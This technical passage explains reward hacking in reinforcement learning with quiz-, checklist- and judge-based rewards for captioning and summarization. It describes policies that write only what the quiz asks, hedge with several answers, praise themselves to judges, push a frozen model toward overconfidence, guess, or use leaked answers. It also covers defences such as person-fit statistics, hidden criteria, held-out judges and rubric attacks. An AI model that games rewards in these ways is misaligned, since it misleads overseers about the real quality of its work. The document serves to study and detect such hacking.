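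The false-accept and false-reject rates can be used to decide when to switch from multiple choice to free text. With four options, a false-accept rate of 0.25 and a false-reject rate of 0.05 leave 70% of the difference between captions. If free-text grading has rates of 0.03 and 0.12, it would leave 85%. By this measure, free text is better than the four-option format if its two rates add up to less than 0.30.

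Unlike lucky guesses, which are spread fairly evenly over captions, matching errors may affect some captions more than others. If the answerer repeats the caption's phrasing and the matcher is more likely to accept answers worded like the key, captions that use the question writer's vocabulary will score higher. A designer should therefore test the matcher on paraphrases of correct answers before using it in a reward.

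## How a policy can raise its score without better output

The policy writes its caption before the program shuffles the options, so it can't exploit an answerer's preference for option A. Other weaknesses depend on the text itself, and the policy can learn to exploit them during training. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

A weakness does harm only if the policy finds it often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi describe this in arithmetic experiments where a faulty marking program accepted any output containing a certain trigger. The loss of accuracy depended on the product of the trigger's reward and how often the policy initially used it. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's accuracy collapsed. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under correct marking.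 The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### Writing only what the quiz asks

*LineupRL* prints three captions of the same time series, each from a captioner trained with a different reward. The quiz-trained captioner's caption names 21 time positions and no values in 918 characters. It lists the drops from step 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 separately, but a reader can't tell how far the series falls. The lineup-trained captioner's caption gives nine time positions and nine values in 668 characters.

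The quiz-trained captioner didn't need any trick for this, since its quiz asked almost only about times.

Checklists have a similar bias towards including things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 12,956 checklist items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of correctness and omission criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

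Three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

A quiz probably has the same bias, since an invented kite in a caption costs nothing unless a question happens to ask about kites.

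### Listing several answers

Suppose the policy can't tell whether a dog's collar is red or blue, and both are equally likely. It can commit to red or write "red or blue". If the answerer picks at random among the options that fit the caption, and guesses among all four when none fits, the expected marks are

commit: 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d) × 0.25

list both: 1 − d/2

where d is the chance that the wrong colour is among the distractors. At d = 0.3, committing earns 0.59 and listing both earns 0.85. At d = 1, both earn 0.5. Distractors that match the policy's likely mistakes therefore remove the gain from hedging, and a designer could collect them from the policy's own wrong captions.

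The LinkedIn summariser similarly began, without being told to, to add a ranked list of jobs the member might want. One list included warehouse manager, assistant manager, sales consultant and general manager, which helps the frozen model if the question is about any of these jobs. Arora and colleagues think such lists could be useful, but they had no reliable way to check them for every member. The lists always appeared in a new paragraph, so the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any summary with more than one paragraph.

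A policy that answers questions directly can also give answers that pass the check without solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi report this for a logic benchmark where the model is supposed to find a general rule, but the program checks only the labels the rule gives to the examples. One trained model listed the labels instead of a general rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Addressing the scorer

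In the *LineupRL* case study, the judge-trained caption contains a description of the series, followed by claims that it captures "every detail of the chart" and that a reader could redraw the chart exactly from the description. *LineupRL* argues that such claims can't earn any reward in a lineup, because they don't help the scorer choose between the four series.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge's checklist score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing or certain words. They recorded the checklist score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the policy started optimising for the bonus, which it did in six of eight settings.

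On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The policy found some weaknesses much later than others. On a set of instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116, the bonus for a format at step 301 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. It found a bonus sooner if good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. A few hundred steps without any sign of hacking are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

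Some judges fail in cruder ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted typical opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs then became just "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

Praise written into a caption is less likely to raise the score from an answerer than from a judge, because the answerer doesn't grade the caption. It uses the caption to answer questions, and praise doesn't help with a question such as what colour the collar is. But the caption is still part of the answerer's prompt, so its text can affect how confidently the answerer responds.

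### Rewards based on answer probability

For the LinkedIn summaries, Arora and colleagues tried a right-or-wrong reward, a confidence-based reward, and a reward for ranking several jobs in the right order. The confidence-based reward was the most prone to hacking.

In their example, the summary from the confidence-trained policy calls the member "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and describes the relevance score as extremely high. A recruiter would learn little from this, but it pushes the frozen model towards "yes". The summary also leaves out most of the member's profile. A judge model rated the summaries from each policy, and people checked its ratings:

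| Training reward | Accuracy | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking | 89% | 78.7% | 96% |

Arora and colleagues suggest that the confidence reward favours decisive details over subtle ones. The formula itself also encourages overconfidence. Write L for log p(yes) − log p(no). If the member has a 60% chance of applying, the expected reward is

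0.6 × L − 0.4 × L = 0.2 × L

which keeps growing with L. The best summary is then one that makes the frozen model certain, although "yes" is right only 60% of the time. If the reward were the log-probability of the correct answer, the expected value would be 0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.6. A scoring rule that is best served by the true probability is called proper.

The researchers clipped the reward to between −4 and 6, which stops its growth but creates another loophole. Half of the training examples were applications, so a summary that made the model certain of "yes" for every job would earn an average reward of (6 − 4)/2 = 1, while a summary that left the model at 50% would earn 0.

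Probability-based rewards can be proper. For example, the first step reward in *MaxIM* is proper because it is the log-probability of the correct answer minus a term that doesn't depend on the summary.

### Guessing from a small answer set

When the policy itself answers the quiz, it can be right by luck. If it can solve 20% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it gets about 40% right, and about half of its rewarded responses contain reasoning that didn't lead to the answer. Training makes that reasoning more likely too.

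Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied this on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Their method tries to separate solved answers from guessed ones:

1. For each response, compute how part of the model would have to change to make that response more likely, and compress the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint.
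2. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
3. Have a strong model inspect 16 responses from each cluster and decide which cluster contains the guesses.

They stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled new responses, and fine-tuned the model on a selection of the correct ones. The baseline TRACE selects responses by cutting the reasoning short at several points and checking how early the model gives the rewarded answer.

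| Training after the early stop | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.6% |
| More reinforcement learning | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on random correct responses | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on responses selected by TRACE | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on responses selected by fingerprint | 53.5% |

The test set has 230 questions, so the drop from 45.6% to 44.3% is a difference of three questions and could easily be chance. More training brought no gain, but the result doesn't show that guessing made the model worse. The evidence for the filter is a little better, since using it led to 12 more correct answers than random selection, though that is still a small number.

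Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, study medical questions, where a policy may give the right option without any reasoning. They subtract a penalty if the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". This takes little compute, but a policy could avoid the penalty by using a phrase that isn't on the list.

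With a separate, frozen answerer, luck is less of a danger. The policy doesn't choose the option, so lucky guesses mostly add noise.

### Answer patterns that don't fit

Exam boards look for cheating with person-fit statistics, which measure how well a candidate's answers fit the test model. A candidate who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong may have seen some of the questions beforehand. One common statistic starts from the log-likelihood of the answers,

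l = sum of [x × log P + (1 − x) × log(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the pass probability at the candidate's estimated ability. It then compares l with the value that the model predicts:

expected l = sum of [P × log P + (1 − P) × log(1 − P)]

variance of l = sum of [P × (1 − P) × (log(P / (1 − P)))²]

fit = (l − expected l) / √(variance of l)

A fit near 0 is normal, and a strongly negative fit means the pattern is improbable. A common cut-off is −1.65, which should flag about 5% of honest candidates.

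In this example, five questions follow the Rasch model, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Any caption that passes three of them has an estimated quality of 0.59, which gives the pass probabilities in the table's first row. The expected l is −2.54, with a standard deviation of 1.10.

| Caption | Animal | Collar | Weather | Toy | Boat's name | l | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass probability | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
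| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | −1.44 | +1.00 |
| B | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | −4.41 | −1.70 |
| C | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | −7.40 | −4.42 |

All three captions get a reward of 0.6. Among captions with three passes, only about 1 in 720 should have caption C's pattern, so it is worth checking. The two easy questions might have wrong answer keys, or the answers to the hard ones might have leaked.

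The cut-off is unreliable for such a short quiz. Of the honest captions with three passes, 8% have a fit below −1.65, compared with 60% when the answerer gets three right by blind guessing. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, but a rising share of flagged captions during training would be a useful warning.

Putting the fit statistic into the reward would be a mistake. Suppose a caption passes every question except the one about the collar, earning 0.8 with a fit of −1.96. Deleting the boat's name lowers the score to 0.6 but raises the fit to −0.81. With a penalty of 0.3 for a fit below −1.65, the caption gets 0.5 with the boat's name and 0.6 without it, so the policy would learn to leave out a true fact to make its answer pattern look normal.

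Even as a warning sign, person-fit misses some of the worst cases. A caption that passes all five questions can't have an odd response pattern, even if it passed by exploiting the quiz. If the policy finds a style that raises the log-odds of passing every question by 1, the Rasch model can't distinguish this from captions that are one unit better. The response patterns still fit the model, and the anchor items all become easier by the same amount, so the check for item drift also suggests that the captions improved.

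During training, a policy takes the same kind of quiz thousands of times and gets a score after every attempt, and the optimiser reinforces whatever raised the score. Test designers can usually ignore this problem because pupils don't get nearly as many scored attempts. The item parameters should at least be estimated from captions written before training, because recalibrating them on hacked captions would treat the hacked patterns as normal.

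### Hidden and rotating questions

Exam boards also limit a question's exposure, the share of candidates who see it. A computerised test that always chose the most informative question would soon use the same few for everyone. The program can pick at random among several good questions, or stop using one that has reached its exposure limit, while the rest of the question bank stays secret.

The risk of a higher score without better output is greatest when the policy answers the questions itself, since it sees every question and may memorise answers. Questions that leak their answers can also ruin training. Wang, Pham and colleagues hid the correct answer to each maths problem in a made-up problem number. The trained model solved only 5.7% of the test problems without using the leaked answer, compared with 48.4% after training on the same kind of problems without the leak.

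A captioner never sees the questions, but it can still learn from its rewards which kinds of fact the quiz asks about. Rotating the questions might slow this down. The closest experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used checklists. It hid a random part of each checklist at every training step and scored every output in a group on the same remaining criteria. GPT-4o-mini judged the training outputs, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate benchmark.

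With the full checklist, Qwen3-8B's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A stricter judge would have given lower scores throughout, but strictness alone can't explain why one score fell as the other rose. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training:

| Share of criteria hidden | Medical | Science |
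|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science task, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with the full checklist. On the medical task, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Each setting had only one training run, though hiding criteria also helped in most of the runs with smaller models.

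Hiding criteria at random doesn't change the proportions of the average reward that each one contributes, so an exploit still raises the reward on average, and it isn't obvious why the method works. Yang and colleagues point out that the reward becomes noisiest for outputs whose lead over others depends on a single criterion, which may slow the learning of narrow tricks. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

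Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of hiding. If two criteria require the same thing and each is independently hidden 50% of the time, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together improved the scores further at every model size.

They also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that vary within a group. Its medical score late in training was 27.0%, below the plain checklist's 28.2%. POW3R had beaten the plain sum in its own study, but that study tested with the same kind of checklist it used for training. The results may differ because a criterion varies most while the policy is still learning to game it, so the extra weight speeds up that learning.

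Rotating the questions in a narrow quiz can't broaden what it tests. The quiz in *LineupRL* had about 26,600 valid questions, more than enough to rotate, but rotating them wouldn't have widened the range of things they asked about. A designer would need to add other kinds of questions, perhaps from several question writers.

### Held-out answerers and held-out questions

The most direct check is to test the captions with an answerer that was not used in training and with questions that were not used in the reward. The policy has adapted to the training answerer if the score rises only with that model, or to the quiz if the score rises only on the training questions.

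*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used three held-out judges to check which checklist gains were real. Every 25 steps, it took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as passed for a response and measured the share of their weight that all three held-out judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

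HealthBench scores showed the same pattern. The policy with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at the end.

Held-out judges can share the training judge's mistakes. The weaker judge made about seven times as many wrong passes as the stronger one, but the types of error were almost the same. Just over a third of the wrong passes came from criteria with several parts, where the response met only some of the parts. Adding more judges may therefore help less than it would if they made different mistakes.

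Held-out judges are also expensive, so the same study tried a check that needs none. The policy writes answers with the checklist in its prompt, and the check measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the checklist is removed. While this gap shrinks, the policy is still learning to satisfy the checklist without seeing it. In all four main runs, the check reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the held-out judges' scores. A quiz designer could put the questions in the prompt instead, but the check would miss any fault in the questions.

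The tools cover different exploits:

| Exploit | Person-fit | Rotating questions | Held-out answerer | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only what the quiz asks | Misses it | Helps if the bank is broad | Misses it | Catches it if they cover other content |
| Listing several answers | Usually misses it | Helps if the distractors change | Usually misses it | Catches it if the listed answers are distractors |
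| Addressing the scorer | Misses it if all items rise | Misses it | Catches it unless the weakness is shared | Misses it |
| Memorising a few answers | May catch it | Limits it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Lucky guessing | Catches some of it | Doesn't prevent it | Exposes luck that doesn't repeat | Exposes luck that doesn't repeat |

Swapping the captions can catch some of the remaining cases. The answerer takes the quiz on one image with the caption of another, and should do no better than with no text. If it does better, the captions probably contain generic details that fit many images, or phrases that help with any question.

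*LineupRL* ran a similar check with its forecasting program. On one dataset, the error was 0.181 with each series' own caption, 0.844 with captions from other series and 0.845 with empty captions. The researchers refitted the program each time, so the comparison shows that the captions carried information about their own series, not just the dataset.

### When the questions reward a false answer

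All these tools assume that the key or the checklist is right. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model writes the criteria for a question that the evidence can't answer. The benchmark has 169 such tasks. One is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contain no prevention trials and give no such number.

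The test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and the evidence and writes a scoring rubric.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score.
3. A judge scores this answer and an honest one with the rubric.
4. A checking model compares the attacker's answer with a list of claims that the evidence allows or rules out.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the rules and scores at least as high as the honest one. In the ivermectin task, the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%" because it equated having no trials with having no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 points, while the honest answer scored 36.

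Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. The attacker exploited none of the 45 rubrics based on the lists of allowed claims, so exploitation was avoidable on these tasks. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three models on the hard tasks, but only to 22%–49%.

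The rates depend heavily on the checking model. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, using one set of rubrics and attacks, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study doesn't establish which model is right. It also gives the attacker the rubric, which a policy in training usually doesn't see, but such a policy gets thousands of attempts.

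A quiz can reward a summary for inventing facts. If the source gives no figure but the question writer sets "0%" as the key, a summary that invents that figure passes and one that leaves it out fails. Person-fit statistics won't flag the invented answer if the other answers look normal, and a held-out answerer won't catch it either, because it reads the same false figure in the summary. The designer has to check the key against the source, and can also add "the source doesn't say" as an option, including on some questions where it is correct.

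Writing several quizzes for each source and rotating them might also help, because the faults vary from one attempt to the next. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, the attacker exploited some but not all of them on 27 of the 45 tasks. With three rubrics per task from Claude Sonnet 4.6, this was true of only seven tasks, and the attacker exploited 82% of the rubrics. Rotating quizzes would do little if the question writer makes the same mistake nearly every time.
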